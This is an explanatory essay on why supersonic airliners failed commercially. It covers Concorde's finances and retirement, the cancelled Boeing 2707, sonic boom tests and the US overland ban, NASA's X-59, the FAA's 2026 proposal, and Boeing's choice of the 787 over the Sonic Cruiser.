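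David Henderson, a former chief economist at the Ministry of Aviation, gave the best-known verdict on Concorde in 1977. He said that Britain had made "two of the three worst civil investment decisions in the history of mankind", Concorde and a type of nuclear reactor. Kelsey (2023) reports in *When Missions Fail* that Henderson estimated the two programmes' combined loss at £4.4 billion in 1975 prices, or about £33 billion in 2023 prices. The figure does not separate Concorde's losses from the reactor's.

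Henderson blamed government engineers who favoured the projects and monopolised the advice that ministers received. Civil service etiquette made this worse by restricting what information departments shared with each other. Drawing on research in the National Archives, Kelsey supports this explanation but disputes Henderson's belief that the government had learned nothing. Officials cut back both programmes in the 1970s and stopped trying to leapfrog the United States.

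Supporters of Concorde credit it with benefits beyond its own finances. Rech argued that it helped to rebuild Europe's civil aircraft industry by teaching British and French engineers to work together and by funding research in computing and testing. Guy Smith, a former marketing director at Rolls-Royce, thought it had equipped French industry to build large airliners and so made Airbus credible. This is plausible, but the governments could have gained the same experience by building a subsonic airliner that sold. Airbus succeeded with subsonic airliners, and Christopher Benjamin, a British official on the Concorde project, said that Concorde's cost had limited the government's ability to support other aircraft.

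### The orders that never came

In 1962 officials told the British cabinet that airlines might buy more than 400 supersonic airliners by 1975, including "substantially less than 170" of the Anglo-French design. By 1967, 16 airlines held 74 options on Concorde. The options only reserved places in the delivery queue, and Sir George Edwards, head of the British Aircraft Corporation (BAC), called them "phoney orders".

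Pan American gave up its options on 31 January 1973. TWA followed within hours, and American Airlines and Japan Airlines within days. The remaining customers were the national airlines of Britain and France, the two countries paying for the aircraft.

These cancellations came before the oil crisis began in October 1973, so it did not cause them. Derek John, BAC's marketing director, blamed repeated delays and the aircraft's short range, which ruled out Frankfurt to New York. By the time airlines had to choose, most had already committed to the 747. Peter Champion, another BAC employee, said the manufacturers had wrongly assumed that Concorde could compete with fares about 20 percent higher than other airliners', because they were comparing it with the jets of the early 1960s. By the time it entered service, its competitors had much lower costs per seat.

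More orders would not necessarily have reduced the loss. Jock Lowe, a Concorde captain who also managed the fleet's business for British Airways, said that a Concorde could be sold for at most £30 million to £35 million but cost at least twice that to build. BAC privately hoped to sell 50 or 60. As a rule of thumb, the cost of building each aircraft falls by about 20 percent each time total output doubles. If the 16th Concorde cost £70 million, the 60th would have cost about £46 million, still far above the price.

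Noise might also have limited the fleet. Concorde was about as loud at take-off as a Boeing 707, but newer airliners were quieter and noise rules had become stricter. Lewis suspected that if airlines had flown two or three times as many Concordes from London and New York, public opposition would have ended the flights altogether.

The 20 Concordes built included four prototypes and pre-production aircraft. Fourteen entered airline service, seven with British Airways and seven with Air France.

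### One good route

British Airways began with London to Bahrain, the intended first leg of a route to Australia, and Air France began with Paris to Rio de Janeiro. Both wanted to fly to New York, but Kennedy Airport's operator banned Concorde in March 1976 because of its noise, and the airlines needed a year and a half of negotiation and lawsuits to overturn the ban. A joint service to Singapore stopped in December 1977 after three flights, when Malaysia objected to Concorde's use of its airspace. It resumed later, but the airlines eventually dropped it as uneconomic. Only the New York routes lasted as regular year-round services.

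Flying so little would ruin an ordinary airline, which has to earn back the price of its aircraft before newer ones make them obsolete. John McEnery, the British official in charge of the project from 1978 to 1981, saw that Concorde had no competitor in sight and that the government was prepared to write off its cost. British Airways could therefore limit Concorde to routes where it could fill the seats at high fares.

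British Airways had paid £164 million for five Concordes, and later received two more for £1 each. Spreading the £164 million over ten years added £16.4 million to its annual costs. In 1979 the government let it write off £160 million in exchange for 80 percent of any future surplus from Concorde, but there was no surplus. In 1984 the airline paid £16.5 million for the stock of spare parts, took over the cost of the manufacturers' support and kept all later profits.

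By then, John King, the airline's chairman, had given the Concorde team two years to stop losing money. The team asked passengers what they thought a ticket cost, and most guessed too high. The real fare was then about 25 percent above first class. British Airways raised its fares to match the guesses and, Lowe said, made a profit from then on.

These profits were real but small compared with the cost of the aircraft. Brian Walpole, who ran the Concorde fleet from 1982 to 1989, told the seminar that Concorde accounted for roughly £100 million of the airline's value when the government privatised it in 1987. Prices were by then about two and a half times their 1976 level, so in real terms £100 million was about a quarter of what the first five aircraft had cost. It was about a ninth of Britain's £880 million, even before allowing for inflation. However, the profits did not depend entirely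 on free aircraft. According to Lowe, the support costs that British Airways took over in 1984 were higher in the first year than the depreciation would have been.

By the end of Concorde's service, fuel was not its main expense. At 17 passenger-miles per gallon, a full 5,500 km crossing used about 73 tonnes of fuel. At roughly $0.30 per kilogram, a typical price in 2003, that cost $22,000, or $440 per passenger each way with half the seats empty. AVweb puts late return fares at $10,000 to $12,000. The rest of the fare had to cover crews, airport charges, and spare parts and engineers, whose costs were spread over only a small fleet.

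British Airways' offers give some idea of what travellers would pay for speed. Its *Concorde announcement* (2003) lists a ticket with one flight on Concorde and one in first class at £3,499, and Concorde both ways at £3,999. Replacing the first-class flight with Concorde therefore cost £500 and saved about three and a half hours, or £143 an hour. Replacing a business-class flight cost £1,000, or £286 an hour. These were farewell offers, so regular passengers had usually paid more.

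Few people valued their time highly enough to fly on Concorde. British Airways carried about 2.5 million passengers on it in 27 years, an average of about 250 a day, too few to fill a 747.

### Why the airlines retired it

On 25 July 2000 an Air France Concorde ran over a piece of metal while taking off from Paris. A tyre burst, debris from it ruptured a fuel tank, and the leaking fuel caught fire. Two engines lost thrust, and the aircraft crashed into a hotel, killing 113 people. Concorde's fuel tanks had been damaged six times before, five of them after a burst tyre, but no fire had followed. Three weeks after the crash, the British and French authorities suspended Concorde's certificates of airworthiness.

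Engineers lined the fuel tanks and shielded the wiring near the wheels, and both airlines resumed flights in November 2001. By then, the attacks of 11 September had frightened many travellers away, and companies were cutting costs.

British Airways and Air France announced Concorde's retirement on 10 April 2003. British Airways cited steadily falling revenue and rising maintenance costs, and wrote off £84 million. Air France's chairman, Jean-Cyril Spinetta, called Concorde "a severely and structurally loss-making operation" in Breaking Travel News' *Air France Comment on Concorde*. Airbus had inherited responsibility for the aircraft from its manufacturers, and its chief executive, Noël Forgeard, said that "its maintenance regime is increasing fast with age". Forgeard promised to support the airlines until the last flight.

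FlightGlobal reports some of the figures behind these statements. Airbus expected maintenance over the next few years to cost £40 million more than the airlines had projected. Air France's maintenance costs had already risen by 72 percent. Every change was expensive because the fleet was small. A new cockpit security door cost $300,000 on a Concorde, compared with as little as $25,000 on a Boeing. Demand had also fallen. Air France was filling about half its seats before the war in Iraq began in March 2003, and a fifth afterwards. At British Airways, premium travel sales were down 37 percent.

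Three weeks later, British Airways' chairman, Lord Marshall, gave a different explanation. He said the airline would have been keen to continue if the French had shared the extra maintenance costs, but Airbus refused to support the aircraft beyond October (Webster, 2003, *BA chief blames French for killing off Concorde*). An airliner cannot fly without a certificate of airworthiness, and according to Heritage Concorde, an enthusiasts' site, Airbus held Concorde's and would not pass it on. Sir Richard Branson, the chairman of Virgin Atlantic, offered to take over British Airways' Concordes for £1 each if the figures looked good enough, but the aircraft could not have flown without Airbus.

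Marshall had reason to shift the blame, since many British people wanted Concorde to keep flying. But the two accounts are compatible. Once Air France stopped, British Airways would have had to pay for all the support itself, and Airbus had little reason to keep specialists and suppliers for one customer with seven aircraft.

The extra maintenance alone need not have ended the service. If British Airways had paid the whole £40 million over four years and carried 40,000 passengers a year, the maintenance would have cost £250 for each passenger on each flight, an eighth of the £2,000 price of a single crossing in the farewell sale. Fares could probably have covered that on full flights, but not on half-empty ones.

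National Geographic's *Supersonic Flight Didn’t End With Concorde. It’s (Quietly) Coming Back* (2026) says that customers did not want to pay and that most flights were half-empty. This fits Air France's last years with Concorde, but Spinetta said the aircraft had been profitable for the airline until the crash, and British Airways had been making money on it since the 1980s. The collapse in demand after 2001 therefore seems to be the main reason Concorde was retired when it was. The crash also contributed, because it kept Concorde out of service for over a year and added to its costs, and Airbus's decision meant the airlines could not wait for passengers to return.

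Before the crash, British Airways expected its Concorde airframes to remain usable until 2006 and possibly 2012, so the events of 2000 to 2003 probably shortened Concorde's career by only three to nine years. No successor was ready because airlines had turned down the first supersonic airliner in 1973, and no manufacturer had since found a way to build one that they would buy at full price.

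## The American supersonic airliner and the ban on sonic booms over land

Around 1960, much of the aircraft industry expected long flights to become supersonic within about ten years. According to McLean, a US Senate subcommittee reported in July 1960 that air transport authorities generally saw a Mach 3 airliner as "the next logical step" after the first jets. In *Trends in Commercial Air Transport*, a Boeing paper from about the same time, Goodmanson and Romberg expected the first supersonic airliners in about 1970 and thought some 450 would be needed by 1975.

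Their reasons were that cruise speed had risen with each generation of airliners and that every successful new airliner but one had lowered the cost of flying a seat one mile. They expected costs to keep falling up to about Mach 2, because a faster aircraft does more work in a day. By their figures, a 130-seat airliner flying at Mach 2 for eight hours a day would do about 2.1 times the work of a 707 with the same number of seats.

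Goodmanson and Romberg also recognized the limits of this argument. They assumed that a Mach 3 airliner would fly only six hours a day, so it would do no more work than the Mach 2 airliner. A shorter flight helps an airline only if the aircraft can fit in another trip, and few passengers want to take off or land in the middle of the night. They also expected fuel to make up about half of a supersonic airliner's direct operating cost, which made it vulnerable to higher fuel prices and to rivals with better engines.

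Boeing expected supersonic airliners to take over long-distance passenger travel, so it designed the 747 to carry freight once they did. It put the cockpit above the main deck so that the nose could open for cargo, which gave the aircraft its hump. Boeing thought it might sell about 400 before the type became obsolete. It never finished a supersonic airliner, and it went on building 747s until 2022, for a total of 1,574.

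### The Boeing 2707

President Kennedy announced an American supersonic airliner in June 1963, the day after Pan American took options on Concorde. Goodmanson and Romberg had written that no American manufacturer could afford to develop one alone. The government offered to pay 75 percent of the development cost and later raised its share to 90 percent. It planned to recover the money through a royalty on each aircraft sold. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, ran the programme, and at the end of 1966 it chose Boeing's design, the 2707, over one from Lockheed.

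The 2707 was to cruise at Mach 2.7, or about 2,870 km/h. At that speed the air at the nose reaches about 259 °C, so Boeing had to use titanium instead of Concorde's aluminium. On a 5,500 km flight, the 2707 would have been 37 minutes faster than Concorde. The more important difference was that it would have had more than twice as many seats.

| Date | Design | Wing | Seats | Take-off weight | Weight per seat |
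|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1960 | Boeing study | Fixed | 150 | 181–204 tonnes | 1.2–1.4 tonnes |
| 1966 | 2707, first version | Swinging | 250–300 | About 306 tonnes | 1.0–1.2 tonnes |
| 1968–1971 | 2707-300 | Fixed | 234 | About 340 tonnes | 1.5 tonnes |

Concorde's designers had accepted a wing that worked tolerably at both low and high speeds. Boeing tried to avoid the compromise with a wing that pivoted. The pilot would sweep it back for supersonic flight and spread it for take-off and landing, when a long, nearly straight wing gives the most lift for its drag.

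The pivots had to carry the whole load of the wing, and they and the structure around them were heavy. As on Concorde, the payload was small, and any extra weight reduced it. In the Boeing study, the passengers and their bags made up less than 8 percent of the take-off weight, so extra structure weighing 4 percent of the take-off weight would have reduced the payload by at least half. Boeing gave up the swing wing in October 1968 and started again with a fixed triangular wing and a tail. By early 1971 the government had spent close to $1 billion, and Boeing had not finished either of its two prototypes.

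### Sonic booms over Oklahoma City

The shock waves from a supersonic aircraft's nose, wings, engines and tail merge on the way down into two sudden jumps in pressure, which people hear as the sonic boom. Engineers measure its strength as overpressure, the rise above normal air pressure, in pounds per square foot (psf). Concorde's boom was about 2 psf, a thousandth of normal air pressure, but it sounded loud because the pressure changed so abruptly.

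The boom follows the aircraft for as long as it flies supersonic. As a rule of thumb, people hear it across a strip one mile wide for every 1,000 feet of altitude. An airliner flying supersonic for 2,000 miles across the United States at 65,000 feet would therefore expose about 130,000 square miles to its boom. At the country's average population density in 1970, about 9 million people would have heard each flight, or 36,000 for every passenger if the aircraft carried 250.

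Boeing's engineers knew about this problem before the programme began. Goodmanson and Romberg noted that high-flying fighters caused little trouble, but a large airliner makes a stronger boom because it needs far more lift. They expected the boom to be loud enough to annoy people and break some windows even from 70,000 feet. They called supersonic flights across the populated United States "extremely doubtful" and left out routes with a boom problem when they estimated the fleet of 450.

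The FAA wanted to know how much sonic boom noise people would put up with. From February to July 1964, military pilots flew supersonic over Oklahoma City about seven times a day, producing 1,253 booms, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde* (2026). The typical boom was about 1.1 pounds per square foot in the early weeks and 1.6 by the end. The National Opinion Research Center interviewed nearly 3,000 adults three times during the test. The share who said they could learn to live with eight booms a day fell from 91 percent in the first round to 81 percent in the second and 73 percent in the third.

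Residents filed more than 4,600 formal damage claims, mostly for broken glass and cracked plaster. The government paid 229 of them, about $12,800 in total. These figures don't settle how much damage the booms did, because plaster also cracks with age, the FAA had no similar city without booms for comparison, and homeowners had little means of proving the cause.

The test probably made booms seem more acceptable than they would have been from regular airline flights. The pilots flew only by day, on a schedule that residents knew. The booms were weaker than an airliner's, and people knew they would stop in the summer. Many people in Oklahoma City also worked in aviation, at a large air force base or at the FAA's training centre.

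The survey also could not show why tolerance fell. The booms became stronger over the weeks, so people may have been reacting to the strength, the repetition or both. The FAA could have separated the two effects by keeping the booms at a constant strength in one city and making them stronger over time in another.

Even so, the results were bad for the 2707. If 27 percent of the 9 million people under a busy route could not accept the booms, each such route would have had about 2.4 million opponents. That estimate assumes people would have reacted to the 2707 as they did in the survey, but the airliner would have been louder and might have flown at night.

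### The vote in Congress

The Senate first voted against further money for the 2707 in December 1970, by 52 to 41. A compromise with the House of Representatives kept the programme going until March 1971, when the House narrowly voted to stop it and the Senate agreed by 51 to 46. In May the House reversed itself by four votes, but Boeing warned that restarting would cost at least $500 million more, and the Senate refused by 58 to 37.

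The argument over cost was about who should bear the risk. Supporters pointed to jobs, exports and competition from Concorde and the Soviet Tu-144. They said the government would recover its investment once Boeing had sold about 300 aircraft, but airlines had taken options on only about 120. Opponents, led by Senator William Proxmire, replied that private lenders would have paid for the aircraft if it was a good investment. Economists as far apart politically as Milton Friedman and John Kenneth Galbraith opposed the subsidy.

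President Nixon's administration promised not to allow supersonic airliners to make sonic booms over the country. This answered the residents' objection but weakened the business case, because it ruled out supersonic flights across the United States.

Noise around airports was harder to avoid. The sound power of a jet of exhaust rises with roughly the eighth power of its speed, so doubling the speed of a jet of the same width produces about 256 times as much sound power. Subsonic airliners were becoming quieter because their large fans moved more air more slowly, but a supersonic airliner needs a narrow engine with a fast exhaust. The physicist Richard Garwin, who had led a government review of the programme, testified that the 2707 would make as much noise as 50 jumbo jets taking off together. Boeing and General Electric, which was developing the engines, then changed the design. In early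 1971 an advisory committee concluded that the aircraft could meet the noise limit for new subsonic airliners.

The last argument against the airliner was that it would damage ozone in the stratosphere, which absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In March 1971 the atmospheric physicist James McDonald told a House committee that water vapour from a fleet of supersonic airliners would destroy some of this ozone and cause thousands of extra cancers a year in the United States. The claim attracted much attention just before the final votes. But the Senate had voted against the programme three months earlier, so cost and noise had probably been enough to persuade the Senate. The House vote was close enough that any one of the arguments might have decided it.

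### How the ozone claim fared

McDonald was partly right, but he had picked the wrong exhaust gas. Later in 1971 the chemist Harold Johnston argued that nitrogen oxides were a much greater threat than water vapour. Any hot engine makes them from the nitrogen and oxygen in the air, and in the stratosphere they react in two steps:

NO + O₃ → NO₂ + O₂

NO₂ + O → NO + O₂

The first step destroys an ozone molecule. The second uses up an oxygen atom that might have formed a new one and regenerates the NO, so one NO molecule can destroy a great many ozone molecules before it leaves the stratosphere. Johnston calculated that 500 supersonic airliners might cut the ozone layer by as much as half.

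Congress paid for a large research programme to check this. The programme reported in 1975 that the 30 or so Concordes and Tu-144s then planned would have an effect too small to detect, but that a fleet of hundreds would need much cleaner engines. A few years later, models revised with new laboratory measurements of one reaction predicted a slight increase in ozone, until further corrections led them to predict a loss again. The IPCC's 1999 report estimated that 1,000 supersonic airliners with engines far cleaner than Concorde's would reduce ozone over the northern mid-latitudes by about 1.3 percent.

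The chemistry proved correct, but the effect was much smaller than Johnston's upper estimate and depended on the number of aircraft, their altitude and their engines. Nobody could have given Congress a reliable figure in 1971. The research had a lasting benefit, because the same kind of chemistry later explained how chlorine from spray cans and refrigerators damages the ozone layer.

### The ban of 1973

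The FAA proposed a ban on civil supersonic flight over the United States in 1970 and adopted it in 1973. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), a proposal to replace the ban, explains why the rule limited speed instead of noise. Researchers in 1973 could not identify an acceptable level of sonic boom, and nobody could reliably monitor or control booms from the ground. Mach 1 was a clear limit that pilots could read off an instrument. The FAA said at the time that it did not object to supersonic speed itself and that a future aircraft might fly supersonic without its boom reaching the surface.

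In 1978 the FAA extended the ban to booms that reach American soil from airliners outside the country, if they are flying to or from an American airport. Concorde's pilots therefore had to slow down well before they reached the coast.

By a rough estimate from 1973 traffic, the ban removed between 34 and 47 percent of the long-haul market within, to and from the United States. American airlines flew about 126 billion passenger-miles on domestic routes that year and 36 billion on international ones. The estimate assumes that between a fifth and a third of the domestic total, or 25 to 42 billion passenger-miles, was on overland flights of more than about 2,000 miles, the shortest that Boeing's forecast counted as suitable. It also assumes that foreign airlines carried as much international traffic to and from the United States as American ones did, and that two-thirds of the combined total,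 or 48 billion passenger-miles, was on long routes mostly over water.

These shares are guesses, but the true share is unlikely to be as low as a tenth or as high as nine-tenths. Losing those sales would also have raised the price of each aircraft. A manufacturer that sells a third fewer aircraft has to recover 50% more development cost from each one, and a manufacturer that sells half as many has to recover twice as much. Similar bans in other countries closed further routes, such as those across Europe.

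Congress had cancelled the 2707 two years before the ban, so the ban cannot have stopped it, and the large airlines had dropped their Concorde options by the time it took effect. Some of its influence came earlier, because everyone involved had seen it coming. For 50 years afterward, anyone who thought of building a supersonic airliner had to plan without the long routes over land.

### NASA's quiet supersonic aircraft

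NASA went on studying supersonic airliners for ten years after the vote. McLean, writing in 1985, thought this research had brought an economically competitive and environmentally acceptable design "very near at hand", yet no manufacturer built one. Work continued on making the boom quieter by changing the shape of the aircraft.

A long, slender aircraft with carefully placed wings and engine can keep its shock waves from merging, which gives the atmosphere time to smooth each one. In a NASA talk, Rathsam said this reduces the boom by 40 decibels of perceived level, a scale that estimates how loud a short sound seems to people. If every 10-decibel drop halves the loudness, the boom would seem about a sixteenth as loud.

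Lockheed Martin built NASA's single-seat X-59, the first piloted aircraft designed from the start to test this. It should produce a "thump" with a perceived level of about 75 decibels or less, according to the Langley Alumni Association (2026). It first flew in October 2025. Wall (2026), in *Going supersonic! NASA's X-59 jet breaks sound barrier for the 1st time*, reports that it reached about Mach 1.1 on 5 June 2026. A week later it reached its design conditions of Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet (Aviation Week, *NASA X-59 Flies At Mach 1.4 ‘Mission Conditions’*, 2026).

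These flights have not shown how quiet the X-59 is, because an F-15 fighter flew alongside it and the fighter's booms drowned out any sound from the X-59 (NASA, 2026). NASA took ownership of the aircraft in November, according to GeekRadar's *NASA now owns the X-59* (2026), and still has to measure what people hear on the ground. It plans to fly the X-59 over American communities from 2027 and survey the residents. Unlike the Oklahoma City test, the new test will cover several places and use booms designed to be quiet.

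Good results from the X-59 would not prove that a quiet airliner is possible, because an airliner would weigh many times as much. Boeing's engineers pointed out in about 1960 that the extra lift a heavier aircraft needs tends to make the boom stronger. Designers would have to keep the shock waves apart on a much larger aircraft while leaving room for passengers and fuel.

### From a speed limit to a noise limit

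In June 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the FAA to repeal the ban within 180 days and to set final noise standards by June 2027. Repeal requires a proposal, public comments and a final rule, so the order did not end the ban by itself. The FAA missed the deadline of 3 December 2025 and published its proposal on 2 July 2026. *New York to Los Angeles in 3 hours* is among the reports that wrongly describe the order as lifting the ban.

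Under the FAA's proposal, a civil aircraft could fly at any speed over the United States as long as its boom did not exceed 0.11 pounds per square foot at the surface. The operator would first have to show, through measurements or modelling that satisfied the FAA, that it could keep to this limit. The operator would then no longer need permission for each flight.

The limit is about an eighteenth of the strength of Concorde's boom. The FAA based it on two studies of the faint pressure changes that remain when the main boom misses the ground, not on what people will tolerate. In one, NASA measured a low rumble, similar to background street noise, beneath a supersonic aircraft. In the other, government researchers recorded weak echoes in New England from Concorde booms that had travelled up into the high atmosphere and bent back down.

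An aircraft can meet the limit today by flying only slightly faster than sound, a technique called Mach cutoff. As a shock wave comes down into warmer air, where sound travels faster, its lower part gets ahead of the rest, so the wave bends upwards and can turn back before it reaches the surface. In still air, this works as long as the aircraft flies more slowly than the speed of sound at the ground. The highest Mach number is therefore

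M = √(T at the ground / T at cruising height) = √(288 / 217) ≈ 1.15

with temperatures in kelvins. That is about 1,225 km/h. A tailwind doesn't help, because what matters is the aircraft's speed over the ground. Boom Supersonic demonstrated the technique in February 2025 with a small test aircraft.

The next table shows what this would be worth between New York and Los Angeles, ignoring climb and descent.

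| Cruise speed | Flight time | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 900 km/h (Mach 0.85) | 4 h 26 min | |
| 1,225 km/h (Mach 1.15) | 3 h 15 min | 1 h 10 min |
| 2,120 km/h (Mach 2) | 1 h 53 min | 2 h 33 min |

The proposal would therefore open the route across the country but save less than half as much time as flying at Mach 2. Pilots would have to fly somewhat slower than Mach 1.15 to allow for changes in the weather. Goodmanson and Romberg had also dismissed the range just above Mach 1 because efficiency drops sharply there.

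The proposal would help aircraft like the X-59 less. Aerospace America notes that the limit is based on pressure, not loudness or annoyance. A shaped boom sounds soft because its pressure rises gradually, but the peak may still be above 0.11 psf. The FAA says it would not permit such flights yet, because it wants more research. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, does not expect to finish its own standard for quiet booms until 2031.

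The FAA also left noise at take-off and landing to a later rule. It does not expect any manufacturer to apply for approval of a supersonic airliner until it sets that standard. The FAA announced the first proposal in *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Supersonic Flight Is Coming* (2026) and promised a second one later in the year.

Congress may make the FAA move faster. According to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*, the House passed a bill in March 2026 that would give the FAA a year to remove the ban on flights whose boom does not reach the ground. A Senate committee approved a similar bill in July. If the two chambers do not pass the same bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to start again in the next Congress.

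As of early December 2026, the 1973 rule is still in force. It is in section 91.817 of the federal aviation regulations, according to DLA Piper's *Proposed FAA rule would allow civil supersonic flight over the United States* (2026). No civil aircraft may exceed Mach 1 over the United States, however quiet it is, without a special authorisation from the FAA, which grants these for research and testing in limited areas, not for carrying passengers. An airliner may fly supersonic over the ocean on its way to or from the United States if its boom does not reach American soil.

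## The Boeing Sonic Cruiser and the 787

In 2001 and 2002 Boeing offered airlines two uses of the same new technology. The Sonic Cruiser would fly 15 to 20 percent faster than other jets, while a conventional airliner would fly at normal speed and cost 15 to 20 percent less to run. The airlines preferred the conventional design, which became the 787. This is the closest there has been to a direct test of demand for speed, because both aircraft would have had about the same number of seats, the same range and the same delivery date. But the airlines were comparing plans that had not yet been built, during a severe slump.

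### Two designs from the same technology

Boeing announced the Sonic Cruiser on 29 March 2001, the same day it gave up on a larger 747. Boeing (2001) described a long-range aircraft that would fly at up to Mach 0.98 and cruise well above 40,000 feet, higher than most airliners. The head of Continental Airlines predicted "the best home run Boeing has ever hit", according to a Stanford University case study. Norris, a journalist at Flight International, reports that Sir Richard Branson of Virgin Atlantic expected to order between three and six.

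At Mach 0.98 an ordinary airliner would have enormous wave drag. Martin Hepperle, an aerodynamicist at the German aerospace centre DLR, reconstructed Boeing's solution from the company's published drawings. In *The Sonic Cruiser* (Hepperle, 2002), the inner wing's thickness is only 3 percent of its length from front to back. The wing has nearly twice the area of a Boeing 767's, because the air at 15 km is only 15 percent as dense as at sea level. The engines sit inside the back of the wing, and a small extra wing near the nose helps balance the aircraft. Hepperle calculated that the air over the outer wing would still be supersonic.

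Boeing's engineers needed a slower aircraft to compare with the Sonic Cruiser, so they applied the same lightweight composites and electrical systems to a conventional design. Boeing later called this design the Super Efficient Airplane. The table compares the two aircraft as Boeing presented them in late 2002, using figures from Norris and from The Seattle Times' *Boeing to scrap Sonic Cruiser in shift from faster to cheaper*.

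| | Sonic Cruiser | Super Efficient Airplane |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise speed | Mach 0.96–0.98 | Same as existing jets |
| Seats | 200–250 | 200–250 |
| Range | 13,900 km | 13,900 km |
| Fuel per passenger, compared with a 767-300 | 8–11% less | 17–20% less |
| Operating cost per seat, compared with a 767 | About the same | 15–20% less |

The Sonic Cruiser's fuel figure follows from Boeing's statement that the Super Efficient Airplane would burn about 10 percent less.

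Boeing asked roughly two dozen airlines to choose between speed and fuel efficiency, according to the Associated Press article *Boeing mulls speed vs. fuel efficiency in upcoming plane*. Norris reports that at a meeting in Seattle in late October 2002, none of them rated the Sonic Cruiser's speed highly. Boeing dropped the design that December. The 787 entered service in 2011, and airlines have since received more than 1,000. It cruises at Mach 0.85, so the Sonic Cruiser would have been only 13 to 15 percent faster, about the advantage Convair promised for its 990 over the 707.

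### What an hour had to be worth

By the full-cost formula, the faster aircraft is the better choice if the time it saves is worth more to passengers than the money the slower one saves. The break-even point is

value of time = cost per passenger × share of cost saved / hours saved

Flying 17 percent faster cuts a seven-hour flight to just under six hours. Airlines for America's *U.S. Passenger Carrier Delay Costs* (2025) puts the average cost of an American airliner in 2024 at $100.76 for each minute in use, or about $42,300 for seven hours. If the average aircraft has 150 seats and flies 83 percent full, that is $340 per passenger. A saving of 15 to 20 percent would be $51 to $68, so passengers would have to value their time at about $50 to $67 an hour for the faster flight to break even.

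American officials use their own values of time, based on travellers' incomes, to judge whether a new runway or safety rule is worth its cost. The US Department of Transportation (2003) published one set soon after Boeing's decision. The FAA's *Treatment of Time* gives the current set. The last column adjusts it for inflation.

| Purpose of trip | 2003 guidance, in 2000 dollars | Current guidance, in 2015 dollars | Current guidance, in 2024 dollars |
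|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | $23.30 | $36.10 | $48 |
| Business | $40.10 | $63.20 | $84 |
| All air travel | $28.60 | $47.10 | $62 |

At current values of travel time, the two aircraft are nearly even. The average traveller's $62 an hour falls inside the break-even range, while business travellers are well above it and personal travellers just below. The comparison was slightly less favourable to the faster aircraft in 2002. If airline costs have risen in line with other prices, the break-even range in 2002 was $28 to $37 an hour in 2000 dollars, and the official average of $28.60 was near the bottom of that range.

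When the average traveller is close to indifferent, an airline has good reason to pick the cheaper aircraft. Lower costs help the airline whatever its passengers think, but saving them an hour is profitable only if they pay more for it. The Seattle Times explains that airlines had hoped to charge frequent business travellers a higher premium for the Sonic Cruiser, but since the dot-com collapse those travellers had been flying less and paying cut-rate fares.

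These figures are rough because American airliners are mostly smaller than the Sonic Cruiser and fly shorter routes. If a seat on a long-haul aircraft cost a quarter less, the break-even would fall to between $38 and $50 an hour, and the average traveller would prefer the faster flight.

The difference in cost between Boeing's two designs is also uncertain. Fuel made up a third of the 2024 operating cost, so burning 10 percent less would save only about 3 percent of the total. If that had been the only difference, the break-even would have been $11 an hour, and airlines should have readily chosen the faster design. So either the Sonic Cruiser would have cost much more to buy and maintain, or airlines did not believe Boeing's fuel figure.

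### Turning saved time into extra trips

A faster airliner can also carry more passengers in a year. Walt Gillette, who ran the Sonic Cruiser project, told airlines that they could get at least 20 percent more use out of each aircraft, according to Stanford University. For example, he said that saving five hours on a round trip between London and Singapore would let an airline fly 25 percent more people a year.

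If crew, maintenance and ownership costs all fell in proportion to flight time, an airline would save about $31 per passenger on the seven-hour flight: $17 on crew, $9 on maintenance and $5 on ownership. Boeing probably counted on such savings when it estimated that the Sonic Cruiser would cost about as much to run as a 767. Without them, the break-even would have been $81 to $98 an hour, around or above the value of a business traveller's time.

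Airlines can't always use the time a faster aircraft saves. The best evidence comes from work NASA commissioned in the 1970s, when it was studying supersonic airliners. *Study of the Impact of Cruise Speed on Scheduling and Productivity* (Bond, Carroll and Flume, 1977) reports timetables that planners at TWA and Braniff drew up for aircraft with six different cruise speeds. The planners tried to carry the passengers forecast for 1995 with as few aircraft as possible. They had to respect night curfews and passengers' preferred hours, and leave time for maintenance and at least 90 minutes between most flights. The table shows how many 290-seat aircraft they needed.

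| Cruise speed | North Atlantic | Pacific | North to South America | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mach 0.70 | 34 | 29 | 31 | 94 |
| Mach 0.82 | 34 | 24 | 30 | 88 |
| Mach 1.4 | 21 | 18 | 20 | 59 |
| Mach 2.0 | 16 | 14 | 16 | 46 |
| Mach 2.2 | 16 | 13 | 14 | 43 |
| Mach 2.7 | 16 | 12 | 14 | 42 |

Mach 0.82 is 17 percent faster than Mach 0.70, the same gain as in the Sonic Cruiser example. On the North Atlantic, the higher speed shortened the average flight by 1 hour and 23 minutes but did not reduce the number of aircraft needed, because the time saved was too short for another crossing. Across the Pacific, the time saved allowed extra flights, and each aircraft did 21 percent more work. For all three route systems combined, work per aircraft rose by only 7 percent.

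Gillette's 20 percent was therefore plausible for some very long routes but too high for an airline's whole network. Part of the crew saving is also doubtful because pilots' pay generally rises with an aircraft's speed and weight, as Bond and colleagues note. Airlines could also get more flights from their subsonic aircraft, at lower cost, by shortening the time between flights. In the study, cutting the minimum time by half an hour generally helped aircraft at both subsonic speeds.

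### Could Boeing have delivered what it promised?

Some of the promised time savings were impossible at the promised speed. Flight International recalls that the Sonic Cruiser was expected to save two hours on transatlantic flights. Flying 20 percent faster shortens a seven-hour flight by only 70 minutes, and saving two hours would require flying 40 percent faster. Stanford University reports a promise to cut the trip from San Francisco to Tokyo by a third, which would require flying 50 percent faster. Boeing may have been including the time passengers would save by not changing planes. Hepperle counted only cruising time and found that a flight of 3,000 nautical miles (5,556 km) would take 5.3 hours instead of 6.3.

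Boeing and Airbus disagreed widely about how much fuel the Sonic Cruiser would burn. In March 2002 Gillette said that it would be as efficient as slower aircraft on similar routes and would not need higher fares, according to the Associated Press's *Boeing boasts of Sonic Cruiser’s speed, efficiency* (2002). Airbus claimed that it would burn 40 percent more fuel than existing airliners.

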